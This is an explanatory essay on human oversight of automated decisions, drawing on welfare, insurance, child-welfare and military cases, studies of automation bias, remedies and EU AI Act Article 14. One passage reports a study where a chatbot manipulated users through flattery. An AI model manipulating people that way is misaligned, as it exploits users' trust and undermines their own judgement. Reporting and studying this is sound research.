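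Twenty harmful test files would probably be enough to detect a fall from 17 catches to 10 in a single officer, but a fall from 17 to 15 could easily be luck. To detect a change that small, the agency would need to combine results from many officers. Small tests also produce perfect scores, which make the sensitivity formula unusable because z(100%) is infinite. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* describes the usual correction, which adds half a catch and one file to the totals, so an officer who caught all 20 would count as having caught 20.5 out of 21.

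The agency could run a further test with the system on, in which officers record their own decision before seeing the draft. This would help show whether they fail to notice problems or notice them and then defer. *Beyond AI advice* (2026) uses this kind of comparison to measure how often people accept correct and incorrect AI advice that contradicts their first decision. An officer who first decides that the hospital stay excuses the missed appointment, then approves the refusal after reading the draft, still has the attention the agency wanted to protect. An officer who decides to refuse her before seeing the draft has missed the hospital note without being influenced by the draft.

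## What happens when overseeing automated decisions is a daily job?

The experiments lasted minutes or hours, but some people oversee automated decisions for years, and inquiries, courts and researchers have examined their work. Overseers who let a harmful decision through may not have noticed the harm, or they may have noticed it but lacked the time or power to stop it, or been told by a manager to leave it alone. Only a failure to notice would suggest that their moral attention had faded, and even then they may never have seen the relevant facts.

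Some of the systems involved are too simple to count as AI, but the people overseeing them had much the same job as the benefits officer, who has to choose whether to accept a computer's decision about a stranger.

### Robodebt

Robodebt was an Australian government scheme that demanded money from people who had supposedly been overpaid welfare. Its main flaw was income averaging. Benefits depended on what people earned each fortnight, but the scheme took their total income over a longer period and assumed they had earned it evenly. Suppose a man earned A$2,000 a fortnight for six months, then lost his job and correctly claimed benefits for the next six. Averaging his income over the year would make it seem that he had earned A$1,000 every fortnight and owed money for benefits he was entitled to.

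A Royal Commission, a powerful form of public inquiry, reported in July 2023 that the scheme gave inaccurate results and broke the income rules in the Social Security Act, according to APRA's *Robodebt Royal Commission Overview of Final Report* (2024). The public had heavily criticised the scheme since 2016. The government still kept it going until November 2019, according to the Robodebt Royal Commission's *Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme*, and in 2020 decided to reduce all the averaged debts to zero.

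Some officials saw problems before the Robodebt scheme began. *Frank and fearless advice in the robodebt royal commission final report* (Macdonald, 2023) describes an assistant director in the compliance branch who worried in 2014 that the proposal was going ahead without testing. Other public servants told the commission anonymously that they felt silenced when they raised concerns, and some left the public service. In *More Robodebt frontline staff accounts posted ahead of Royal Commission's final report* (Johnson, 2023), frontline staff wrote that they and their bosses had known the debt recovery was illegal.

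So at least some of the staff noticed the harm and couldn't stop it. We can't tell how many, because people troubled by the scheme were probably more likely to write to the commission. They also wrote after the scheme had collapsed, when it was easier to remember having known it was wrong.

The resignations would also make any measure of empathy misleading. If the people who cared most about claimants left in disgust, the average empathy of the remaining staff would fall even though nobody had become less empathic. Anyone comparing surveys of the office from before and after the scheme could easily mistake this for dulling.

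The commissioner, Catherine Holmes, put much of the blame on people higher up. In her preface, which Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023) republished, she wrote that politicians largely set public attitudes to welfare and should abandon "the narrative of taxpayer versus welfare recipient". She also encouraged senior executives to spend time in service delivery roles, according to the Goulburn Post. Her account fits Hovd's prediction that ethical deskilling appears first in the leadership better than it fits the idea that officers slowly stop noticing people. However, leaders can be indifferent to claimants even when decisions are not automated.

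### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

In the Netherlands, the tax authority wrongly accused thousands of parents of childcare benefit fraud and told them to repay what they had received. NL Times' *Parents faced 'unprecedented injustice' for years in childcare subsidy scandal* (2020) reports that, from 2012, the authority treated parents as fraudsters if they had filled in a form incorrectly or paid too little of the childcare cost themselves. It also treated dual nationality as suspicious, and parents lost their allowance without being given a reason. Many were ruined financially, and hundreds of children were taken from their homes as a result, according to NL Times' *Fraud witch hunt report finds Dutch gov't was "blind to the people"* (2024).

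The authority also used a risk model to select applications for officials to check. In *Xenophobic Machines* (2021), Amnesty International reported that the officials weren't told why the model had given an application a high score. They were worse off than an officer who reads "no good reason given", because they had no stated grounds for suspicion that they could test.

Staff faced different problems in the two scandals. Robodebt's debts were often false, so an official could have found the mistake by comparing them with a few payslips. In the Dutch cases, the parent often had made a mistake on a form, and the injustice was treating it as fraud. A parliamentary inquiry found in 2020 that "an administrative error without malicious intent" could trigger a fraud investigation, AP reported. An official could understand what this would do to a family and still believe that the law required it.

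In 2017 Sandra Palmen, a lawyer at the tax authority, advised in a memo that the authority had acted wrongly and should compensate parents, but it didn't follow her advice.

The inquiry criticised ministers, civil servants, parliament and even judges, according to DutchNews' *'Unparalleled wrong' was done to parents accused of childcare fraud* (2020). The judges heard individual cases and presumably didn't work through a queue of risk scores, yet they also failed to protect parents. This suggests that the harsh rules could have produced much of the injustice without computers dulling anyone's empathy or moral attention.

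A second inquiry, reported in the Dutch House of Representatives' *Blind voor mens en recht* (2024), asked how the scandal could have happened. The causes that NL Times lists are mostly institutional, although the report's title, which means "blind to people and the law", sounds like a description of lost moral attention. Stricter fraud laws made agencies punish innocent mistakes, while digitisation and budget cuts reduced the help available to people who struggled with forms. The cuts also gave staff fewer chances to hear from those people, which may have made the harm harder to notice and to put right.

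### Insurance doctors who approve refusals in batches

Many American states require a doctor to review a health insurance claim before the insurer refuses it on medical grounds. At Cigna, one of the largest insurers, a system called PxDx checked each test or treatment against a list of the diagnoses that Cigna accepted as grounds for paying for it. According to internal documents and former employees cited by ProPublica, company doctors then signed off on the refusals in batches without opening the patients' files. "It takes all of 10 seconds to do 50 at a time," one former doctor said.

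Over two months in 2022, Cigna's doctors refused more than 300,000 claims this way, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each, or about 100 hours in total. One doctor refused 121,000 claims, which would have taken about 40 hours at the average speed. The doctors received a monthly scorecard showing how fast they had cleared their cases.

In 1.2 seconds, a doctor who cares about patients can't find any more mistakes than one who doesn't, so we can learn almost nothing about the doctors' empathy from these figures. Two former Cigna doctors told ProPublica that the system was unfair to patients. They had noticed a problem but lacked the time or information to deal with it in individual cases.

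Cigna had noticed some of the harm. In 2014, it considered adding a test for nerve damage to the list. In an internal presentation, it estimated that this would lead to 17,800 more refusals a year and save about $2.4 million, or roughly $135 per refusal. Cigna added the test, though the presentation also acknowledged that the change would "create a negative customer experience". In another document, the company predicted that only 5% of people would appeal against a PxDx refusal, so the doctors would rarely have learned about their mistakes.

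More careful review didn't always help. Nick van Terheyden, a doctor, appealed after Cigna refused to pay for a $350 vitamin D test. A second Cigna doctor upheld the refusal because his records showed no earlier vitamin D deficiency, even though the test had just found one. An independent doctor later decided the test had been necessary. The second reviewer apparently had the relevant records but didn't consider that a patient can't document a deficiency without being tested for it.

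Cigna called ProPublica's reporting "biased and incomplete". It said the system was meant to speed up payments, and that refusals didn't deny anyone care because the reviews took place after treatment. In its response to a lawsuit, Cigna (2025) also denied that PxDx is an "algorithm".

No court has yet decided whether these reviews were unlawful. In the *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendants' Motion to Dismiss* (US District Court for the Eastern District of California, 2025), Judge Dale Drozd found no evidence that PxDx had processed the claims of three of the six plaintiffs. He allowed others to argue that Cigna had breached its duties to them. According to Courthouse News, he reasoned that a medical director who merely "pushes the button" goes against the plan's wording and abuses their discretion. But a judge deciding a motion to dismiss has to assume that the plaintiffs'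 allegations are true.

Two plaintiffs remained in August 2026, when both sides proposed new deadlines in a *Joint Stipulation and [Proposed] Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026). The plaintiffs would ask the court in October to let them represent a larger class of patients, and written arguments on that request would continue until March 2027. The existing schedule set the trial for November 2027. A similar case about PxDx is under way in Connecticut.

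Plaintiffs suing UnitedHealth allege that the company used nH Predict in place of doctors to refuse coverage. The software forecasts things like how long a patient will stay in a nursing facility. In its *Defendants' Memorandum in Opposition to Plaintiffs' Motion to Compel Discovery Responses* (2026), UnitedHealth Group replies that its roughly 2,000 care coordinators can approve care but can't refuse it. It says that only its doctors, who number about 122, can refuse care, and that they don't rely on nH Predict.

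If that is accurate, the arrangement protects patients better than batch refusals do. The forecasts might still influence who gets refused, because coordinators use them to help decide when to review a patient's stay. An earlier review means coverage can end sooner, even if the doctor never sees the forecast. UnitedHealth says coordinators set the review dates using their own clinical judgement.

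The US District Court for the District of Minnesota hasn't decided who is right. In its *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order* (2026), the court gives the plaintiffs until 31 December 2026 to ask to represent other patients and expects the case to be ready for trial around 6 December 2027.

### Child-welfare workers who overrode the score

The best evidence that people can stay alert in this kind of job comes from Allegheny County, Pennsylvania. When someone reports a concern about a child, a worker decides whether the county should investigate the family. Since August 2016, these workers have also seen a risk score from the Allegheny Family Screening Tool.

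*Extended Analysis of "How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions"* (Stapleton, Cheng and colleagues, 2022) compares the workers' decisions with what would have happened if the county had investigated every child with a high score.

| | Black children investigated | White children investigated | Gap |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Workers before the tool | 50.5% | 42.7% | 7.8 points |
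| Workers with the tool | 50.2% | 43.1% | 7.1 points |
| High scores alone (hypothetical) | 67.9% | 50.0% | 17.9 points |

The racial gap in the workers' decisions was smaller than the score alone would have produced, but about the same as in their own earlier decisions. This is still encouraging about human overseers, because after almost two years with the tool, the workers' decisions as a group had not moved towards its more unequal pattern.

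The size of the hypothetical gap depends on what counts as a high score. Even if the county had investigated only children whose scores were high enough to make investigation the default, it would have investigated 32.5% of Black children and 20.8% of white children. That 11.7-point gap is still larger than the workers' gap.

It isn't clear whether the workers' decisions were more accurate than the score alone. In the original analysis, the score alone was 4.5 percentage points more accurate than workers using it. After the county supplied corrected data, the workers were two points more accurate. Stapleton and colleagues concluded that neither result was reliable, and noted that the workers and the tool weren't trying to predict the same thing.

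A technical fault provided a more direct test of whether workers could spot mistakes. For a time, the tool showed some miscalculated scores. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) found that workers were less likely to follow a score when it was wrong, even where they needed a supervisor's approval to override it. In signal detection terms, this is some evidence of sensitivity, because workers who had only become suspicious of the tool would have rejected correct scores just as often.

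These workers had advantages that the Robodebt staff and the Cigna doctors lacked. They knew what the caller had alleged, which the score didn't take into account, and they could look at the family's history themselves. They also had real discretion over some reports. The county automatically investigated more serious types of report and those about families it was already working with, so the study left these out.

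*Better Together?* (2025), a field experiment on child protection, found that giving workers access to a risk score reduced unwarranted racial disparities in investigations of low-risk children. The researchers suggest that a low score prompted workers to compare a Black child with other low-risk children instead of relying on a stereotype. In Green and Chen's laboratory study, by contrast, a risk score seemed to widen the racial gap in pretrial detention. The child-protection workers may have been more motivated to use the score well, since they told the researchers they wanted greater equality.

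Fairer decisions don't prove that these workers felt more for families, or that they would still notice problems after ten years. Allegheny may also be unusual, because a county that shares its data with outside researchers may be better run than most places that have considered using predictive tools in child welfare. Twenty-six American states had done so by 2021, according to a survey cited in *Algorithmic Harms in Child Welfare* (2023).

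### Moderators, data raters and red-teamers

Content moderators decide whether posts break a platform's rules, often after software has flagged them. In *Content Moderator Mental Health, Secondary Trauma, and Well-being* (2024), Spence and colleagues found that more than a quarter of the moderators they surveyed had moderate to severe psychological distress. Moderators who more frequently saw disturbing material had more distress and more secondary trauma, meaning trauma symptoms that come from exposure to other people's suffering.

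The Guardian reported in December 2024 that a psychiatrist in Kenya had diagnosed more than 140 former Facebook moderators with post-traumatic stress disorder. Emotional numbness is a symptom of the disorder, so some of them may have become less responsive to others. But they were suing Facebook's owner and its contractor, so we can't use their diagnoses to estimate how common the disorder is among moderators. The harm came from what they had to look at, so an AI system that removed the worst videos before anyone saw them could reduce it. A system that handled only the easy cases would leave moderators to spend all their time on the worst ones.

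Turnover complicates this evidence, as it did with Robodebt, because moderators who can't bear the work tend to leave, and companies rarely publish how many do. A calm, experienced moderator might have become numb, learned to cope, or been less easily upset to begin with.

Data raters label or score text and images so that developers can train AI systems on their judgements. In 2023, TIME reported on Kenyan workers who had labelled descriptions of sexual abuse and violence for OpenAI. Three said their employer expected them to get through 150 to 250 passages in a nine-hour shift, though the employer said 70. At 250, a worker has about two minutes per passage, which is far longer than the Cigna doctors took but leaves little time to recover from one description before reading the next.

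Red-teamers try to make an AI system behave badly so that its developers can fix it. To do this, they may have to write as an abuser would. Pendse and colleagues argue in *When Testing AI Tests Us* (2025) that playing such roles creates mental health risks of its own, and compare red-teamers with actors and therapists. The argument is plausible, but the paper doesn't measure whether the work makes red-teamers less empathic.

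### Approving an AI agent's requests

Many people who use AI agents now oversee them every day without thinking of it as their job. These systems carry out tasks by themselves but may ask for permission before editing a file or running a command. Anthropic reported in *Claude Code auto mode* (2026) that users of Claude Code, its programming agent, approved 93% of these requests.

As with the officer's drafted letters, researchers can't tell from that approval rate alone whether anyone was paying attention. They would also need to know which requests deserved rejection.

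Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that new users let Claude Code act without asking in about 20% of sessions, and experienced users did so in more than 40%. But experienced users also interrupted it more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. They seem to have switched from checking every step to watching for trouble. Most of Claude Code's requests for approval concern computer files, so even a user who approves everything isn't necessarily neglecting another person.

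### The strike on a school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the US-Israeli war against Iran, American missiles struck a school in Minab, Iran. They killed at least 123 children, according to a Bloomberg investigation cited by Erfan (2026) in *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children*. Officials involved in an internal Pentagon review blamed outdated intelligence, staffing cuts and too much reliance on AI.

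According to American press reports recounted in 凤凰网's *五角大楼调查人员：美一系列失误致伊朗小学遭袭* (2026), US analysts had noticed by 2019 that the former military site had changed, but they recorded this in a system not connected to the main intelligence database. Some military staff expected Maven, an AI-enabled targeting system made by Palantir, to flag outdated information. Palantir said it wasn't responsible for the underlying data or for finding flaws in it. If these reports are right, staff took the lack of a warning from Maven as a sign that nothing was wrong, which is automation bias, but the reports don't show that anyone had stopped caring about civilians.

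Members of Congress demanded in July that the Pentagon release its official findings (Stewart and Ali, 2026, *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*). The Pentagon had still not released the internal review in September, when Bloomberg reported on it.

### Why these cases can't isolate lost empathy

When an organisation automates decisions, it usually changes other things too. Suppose the benefits agency introduces AI drafts, doubles each officer's daily quota and starts paying bonuses for speed, all in the same month. If wrongful refusals then rise, the refusal letters won't show whether officers care less about claimants, have less time for each file, or are responding to the bonus.

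UnitedHealth's refusal rate for post-hospital care more than doubled after 2019, according to a US Senate report cited in the US District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order on Motion to Compel Discovery* (2026). But the company had started using the nH Predict software and a new contractor, naviHealth, at the same time, so the rise could have come from the software, the contractor's staff or their instructions. The rise alone also doesn't show how many of the refusals were wrong.

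Inquiries and lawsuits also concentrate on failures, so they tend to miss offices where staff caught the mistakes. None of the investigations had a measure of how attentive staff were before the system arrived, so even clear evidence of indifference wouldn't show that automation had caused it.

The UnitedHealth case may provide some of the missing evidence. The court ordered the company to hand over records going back to 2017 on how it trained, evaluated and paid the staff who recommend whether care should continue. If those records become public, researchers could check whether targets and bonuses changed when the software arrived. Finding no change would rule out one explanation for the rise in refusals, but it wouldn't show whether staff had come to care less about patients.

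## What keeps overseers attentive to the people affected?

An agency that wants its officers to find the hospital note could try several remedies. The best-tested ones slow people down before they accept an AI's answer. But researchers tested them on accuracy, in tasks such as choosing food or reading X-rays, and a person could do well on those tasks without ever wondering why a claimant missed an appointment. The evidence is weakest for the remedies that aim most directly at getting officers to care about the people affected by their decisions.

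### Judging first and other ways to slow acceptance

A cognitive forcing function is a step that makes people think before they decide. In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) tested three of them with 199 people recruited online. Participants looked at pictures of meals and replaced the ingredient highest in carbohydrates with something similar in flavour. A simulated AI made suggestions but picked the wrong ingredient a quarter of the time. Some people saw its suggestion immediately. The forcing functions made others decide for themselves first, click a button to see the suggestion, or wait 30 seconds for it.

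| | Found the right ingredient, all meals | Found it when the AI was wrong |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No AI | 42% | 49% |
| Suggestion shown immediately | 56% | 8% |
| Forcing designs | 57% | 27% |

Forcing undid some of the harm from wrong suggestions, but people still did much worse on those meals than people who had no AI. Forcing also made no difference to the overall score. *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2022) points out that it also makes people rely less on correct advice. That could still be worthwhile for a benefits agency, where a wrongful refusal does far more harm than an unnecessary second look.

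The three forcing designs did not differ significantly, so the experiment gives no reason to prefer having people judge first over making them wait 30 seconds. Forcing may also help some people more than others. On a stricter measure, which also required people to choose the best replacement ingredient, it significantly helped only those who enjoy demanding thought. It may therefore help officers who dislike reading attachments the least.

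*Who Goes First?* (2022) also tested judging before seeing the AI's output, in a small study of 19 veterinary radiologists who checked 40 animal X-rays for 33 possible findings. Eleven saw the AI's flags from the start, and eight made a provisional diagnosis first. When the AI flagged something, the first group agreed with it 71% of the time and the second group 65%. On findings that experts rarely dispute, those who judged first were right slightly more often when the AI was wrong (66% compared with 62%) and slightly less often when it was right (94% compared with 96%). Overall accuracy was about the same, at 90% and 91%.

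The radiologists who judged first revised only 70 of 10,560 diagnoses, although the AI was more accurate than they were. Similarly, a benefits officer who has decided to refuse a claim may stick with the refusal even if the AI's draft then mentions a hospital stay the officer had overlooked.

An unplanned analysis in the same study found that seeing the flags first swayed radiologists mostly on findings that didn't need immediate care, and made little difference on critical ones. The radiologists may have been thinking harder when they knew an animal was in danger. If so, showing officers what a claimant stands to lose might help.

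The wording of a prompt seems to matter too. Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026), in *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans*, had 214 people review an AI's plans for writing tasks. Asking them about the assumptions behind a plan reduced overreliance the most, without making the work feel harder. Asking what would happen if a step changed was less effective, though users thought it more helpful. Using both prompts may have been no better than using one, or even worse. For the officer, a question about assumptions might be "This draft assumes she had no reason to miss the appointment. What supports that?"

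Other results are discouraging. In *AI Watchdog* (2026), 150 people planned a trip and a work presentation with a chatbot that tried to manipulate them, for example through flattery. A warning during the conversation reduced how often they followed the chatbot, from 72% of decisions to 54%. When people also had to write a reply to the warning, the experiment found no detectable benefit over no warning, though with only 30 people in each group it could have missed a modest benefit. The paper also cites a 2026 experiment by Vejandla and colleagues in which forcing failed to reduce bias in AI-assisted decisions about mental health emergencies. Those decisions are much closer to an overseer's work than choosing ingredients.

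### Shorter shifts and smaller caseloads

Laboratory studies have often found that people get worse at spotting rare events the longer they watch. *Fatigue and vigilance in medical experts detecting breast cancer* counts 608 studies of the problem in a medical database, but only four in real workplaces. In one of those four, radar operators looking for submarines were doing worse at 30 minutes, and those looking for aircraft at 45 minutes. In another, 16 radar operators showed no decline.

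The Swiss security research centre CASRA (2018) describes a study of airport baggage screeners whose detection began to fall after ten minutes when their workload was high. The first drop was only 2%, but the decline sped up as the shift went on. This suggests an agency should consider caseload and shift length together. All these studies measured whether people spotted objects or signals, so they are indirect evidence about whether overseers notice a claimant's trouble.

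The argument for smaller caseloads depends more on arithmetic than on experiments, since an officer with ninety seconds per file can't properly read one that takes ten minutes, however much they care. But having more time doesn't ensure that people use it well. The pathologists wrongly deferred to the AI at least as often when they had longer to decide.

### Planted test cases

Airport screeners rarely see a real bomb, so many airports project old X-ray images of weapons onto the images of real bags and then tell screeners whether they caught the fake. *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (2022) gives three reasons for this. Screeners become less ready to respond when threats are very rare, they get no feedback without the fakes, and their employers need a way to measure their performance. EU rules require screeners at many airports to retrain and pass a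 test before returning to work if they find too few fakes. The US Transportation Security Administration says in *Threat Image Projection* that the fakes keep officers "focused and attentive".

A benefits officer who reviews drafted refusals has the same problems. Suppose 20 of every 1,000 drafts are wrong. Planting 30 more wrong ones would raise the error rate from one in 50 to about one in 20 and add 3% to the officer's work. The officer would also be told which planted errors they missed.

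Screeners at the airport in the 2022 study found 88% of the fakes on average. That figure doesn't show whether practice on fakes makes people better at finding real weapons, and the researchers say only that it could. Screeners might instead learn to recognise fakes. When 51 screeners rated 600 of the images, they judged that 34% contained a visible flaw or an unrealistic situation, such as a gun lying on top of a small purse. These problems were much more common in images projected onto loose items in a tray (65%) than in those projected onto bags (8%).

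An invented claimant with suspiciously tidy paperwork would have the same flaw. An agency could avoid it by planting anonymised files from old refusals that were overturned on appeal. It should also plant some correct refusals, to count false alarms. But planted files can test only for harms that somebody has already recognised.

### Showing the person behind the file

The best-known attempt to make a person visible comes from radiology. Turner and Hadas-Halpern (2008), in *The Effects of Including a Patient's Photograph to the Radiographic Examination*, added photographs of patients to their CT scans at a hospital in Jerusalem. All 15 radiologists said they felt more empathy for the patients. Three months later, the same radiologists reread 30 scans that had contained incidental findings (abnormalities unrelated to the reason for the scan), this time without the photographs. In 80% of these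 cases, they did not report the findings the second time.

Of the studies of remedies here, this one comes closest to measuring moral attention. It included questions about empathy and also examined whether people noticed something nobody had told them to look for.

But the 80% figure is much weaker evidence than it looks, because the researchers chose scans whose findings the radiologists had reported the first time. Suppose photographs have no effect, and a radiologist mentions a minor cyst in half of all readings. If researchers pick 30 scans where the first report mentioned one, about 15 of the second reports will leave it out. A fair comparison needs scans that radiologists read twice without seeing a photograph. The Daily Herald reported that the study had such a control group, and AuntMinnie's *Pictures add a lot of words to radiologists' reports* (2008) describes how 96 examinations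 were randomly assigned to three groups. Neither the conference abstract nor the press release gives the control group's results.

The accounts also differ on the study's size. The abstract lists 267 photographed patients and 30 repeated scans, while *Patient Photos Spur Radiologist Empathy and Eye for Detail* (2008), a press release from RSNA, the radiologists' society that hosted the conference, lists 318 and 81. According to the release, researchers often update their data until the meeting. The Daily Herald reported that Turner had not yet submitted the study for publication. The abstract itself calls for larger studies to verify the result, so this study alone is not enough reason for an agency to redesign its screens.

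Even if the effect is real, empathy may not be the cause. The photographs sometimes showed signs of disease, which would be useful even to a radiologist who felt no empathy. Reporting more findings also isn't always better for patients. Diagnostic Imaging's *Will patient pics improve or harm interpretation quality* warns that many incidental findings are harmless, and that confirming this can mean more radiation, a needle biopsy and a good deal of anxiety. The photographs may have lowered the radiologists' threshold for reporting a finding (their criterion, in signal detection terms) without making them better at telling dangerous findings from harmless ones.

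A photograph could also introduce bias. It shows a claimant's race, age and weight, which may appear nowhere else in the file and shouldn't affect whether she gets her money. Green and Chen's participants already reacted more strongly to high risk scores for Black defendants than for white ones, and a photograph would give officers more opportunities to do the same. The claimant's own words seem a better choice, because they can contain the reason she missed the appointment. They favour people who write well, but an officer can partly correct for that by phoning those who don't.

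### Unassisted practice and time with claimants

The World Economic Forum's *The oversight paradox* proposes that people who work with AI should get structured practice without it, just as pilots regularly fly without autopilot. It argues that employers should require this practice rather than rely on individuals' good intentions. It is an opinion piece and doesn't report a test of the proposal.

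The colonoscopy studies weren't designed to test whether practising without AI preserves skill, and their results are mixed. Doctors in the Polish study and the three-year study all kept doing some examinations unaided, but detection fell only in the Polish study. If AI did cause that decline, occasional practice may not be enough to preserve a skill.

An officer who spent every Friday reading files without the system would also need feedback. Having a colleague check the Friday files would help, and AI coaching might too.

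The only support for rotating officers into work with claimants is indirect. It comes from the survey of logistics workers in regular contact with colleagues and from the Robodebt commissioner's advice to senior executives. Still, in a month at the front desk an officer would learn things that aren't in a file, such as how many claimants receive their appointment letters too late. The work could also exhaust officers who are already struggling, so an agency should try it with volunteers in one office before requiring it everywhere.

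### A redesigned screen for a benefits refusal

On the current screen, the officer sees the summary "no good reason given" above a finished letter and a button to approve it. A better screen could combine several of these remedies:

1. **What the officer sees first.** At the top is what will happen if the refusal goes ahead, such as "She loses £90 a week from Monday." Below it are the claimant's own letter and a list of every document in the file by date, with those from the week of the appointment highlighted. There is no summary, draft, risk score or photograph yet.
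2. **What the officer must write.** The officer records a provisional decision and answers one question, "What might explain the missed appointment, and where did you check?"
3. **When the AI's draft appears.** Each factual statement in it links to its source. "No good reason given" turns out to link to an empty box on a form. If the draft mentions a fact the officer hadn't seen, the officer has to decide again with that fact in view, and doesn't simply confirm the first answer.
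4. **What the officer can change.** The officer can pay the claim, refuse it, rewrite the letter, or keep the payments going while they phone the claimant. They can also report a fault that may affect other claims. Every option has a real effect, unlike the pseudo-choices that worried the drone researchers.
5. **What the officer learns later.** Three months on, the officer hears which claimants appealed and what happened. Because few people appeal, a colleague also rechecks a random sample of the officer's decisions, including approvals.

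The first step is mostly a guess based on the radiologists' greater independence when an animal was in danger. The second and third have better support, but only from tests of accuracy. One short question seems wiser than a long form, since prompts can fail and combining them may make things worse. The last step provides the feedback that Vallor thinks moral skill depends on.

The main constraint is time. An officer who spends ninety seconds on each file gets through 280 in a seven-hour day, but only 42 at ten minutes each. An agency that can't hire more officers could let the system pay straightforward claims without review and have its officers review refusals, because a mistaken payment usually does a claimant much less harm than a mistaken refusal.

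To test the screen, the agency could assign it at random to half its officers and plant the same files in both groups' queues. Some files should contain a problem that the question doesn't mention, such as a letter that would humiliate a widow. If officers with the new screen found more hospital notes but fewer humiliating letters, the question would have narrowed their attention. The agency could then return those officers to the old screen for a day to see whether they still asked when the screen didn't require it.

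### What Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires

The EU AI Act is the European Union's main law on AI, and its Article 14 is about human oversight of systems it classes as high-risk. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) lists critical areas of education, public administration, hiring, credit scoring and medicine among the high-risk uses. According to the European Commission's *Article 14*, companies must design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively and reduce risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, overseers must be able to:

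- understand what the system can and can't do, and spot when it goes wrong;
- stay aware of automation bias;
- interpret its output correctly;
- ignore, override or reverse that output;
- stop the system safely.

These duties don't apply yet because amendments that took effect on 27 July 2026 postponed them, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). They will apply from 2 December 2027 to uses listed in the Act's Annex III, such as deciding who is eligible for public benefits, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products such as medical devices. Systems already in use by then are exempt unless their design changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. So a benefits agency that starts using a system before 2 December 2027, and doesn't significantly change its design, could have until 2030 to comply.

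Article 14 names automation bias but not empathy, compassion or moral attention. This omission is fairly minor, because an officer who overlooks the hospital note has failed to prevent a risk to a claimant's rights, whatever the officer felt, and regulators can measure missed notes much more easily than feelings. The wording on automation bias is a greater weakness, because it requires only that overseers can "remain aware" of the bias. A training slide might satisfy that requirement, but the recruiters and bankers in Gaudeul's study relied on a discriminatory system even after a warning.

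The amended Article 4 addresses the people affected slightly more directly. Organisations are to support their staff's AI literacy and, in doing so, consider the people on whom they will use the system. But they don't have to guarantee any particular level of literacy.

### Does training overseers shift the blame?

The anthropologist Madeleine Elish used the term "moral crumple zone" for a person who takes the blame when an automated system fails, despite having had little control over it. Just as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside, this person protects the reputation of the system and of the organisation behind it. Faas and colleagues are similarly concerned that restricting what overseers can do may turn them into scapegoats.

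By this argument, an empathy course for benefits officers could do harm. The agency could send everyone on the course but keep the ninety-second quota and the misleading summary. If a claimant then lost her home, the agency could blame the officer, who had the training and approved the letter anyway. It could use the redesigned screen in the same way, because the screen stores a sentence in the officer's own words about where they looked.

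The objection is right about training that replaces other changes, but not about every effort to make individuals more attentive, because officers with enough time and the right documents can still fail to wonder about an appointment. The agency should fix the quota and the screen before it tries to make the officers more attentive. It should also record how much time each officer had and which documents the screen showed, so that an investigator can see more than the officer's name on a letter.

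Planted files can help separate the two kinds of failure if the agency compares officers with one another. If one officer in 20 misses the discharge note, that officer may need help, but if 19 miss it, the agency should look at its quota and screen before retraining anyone.
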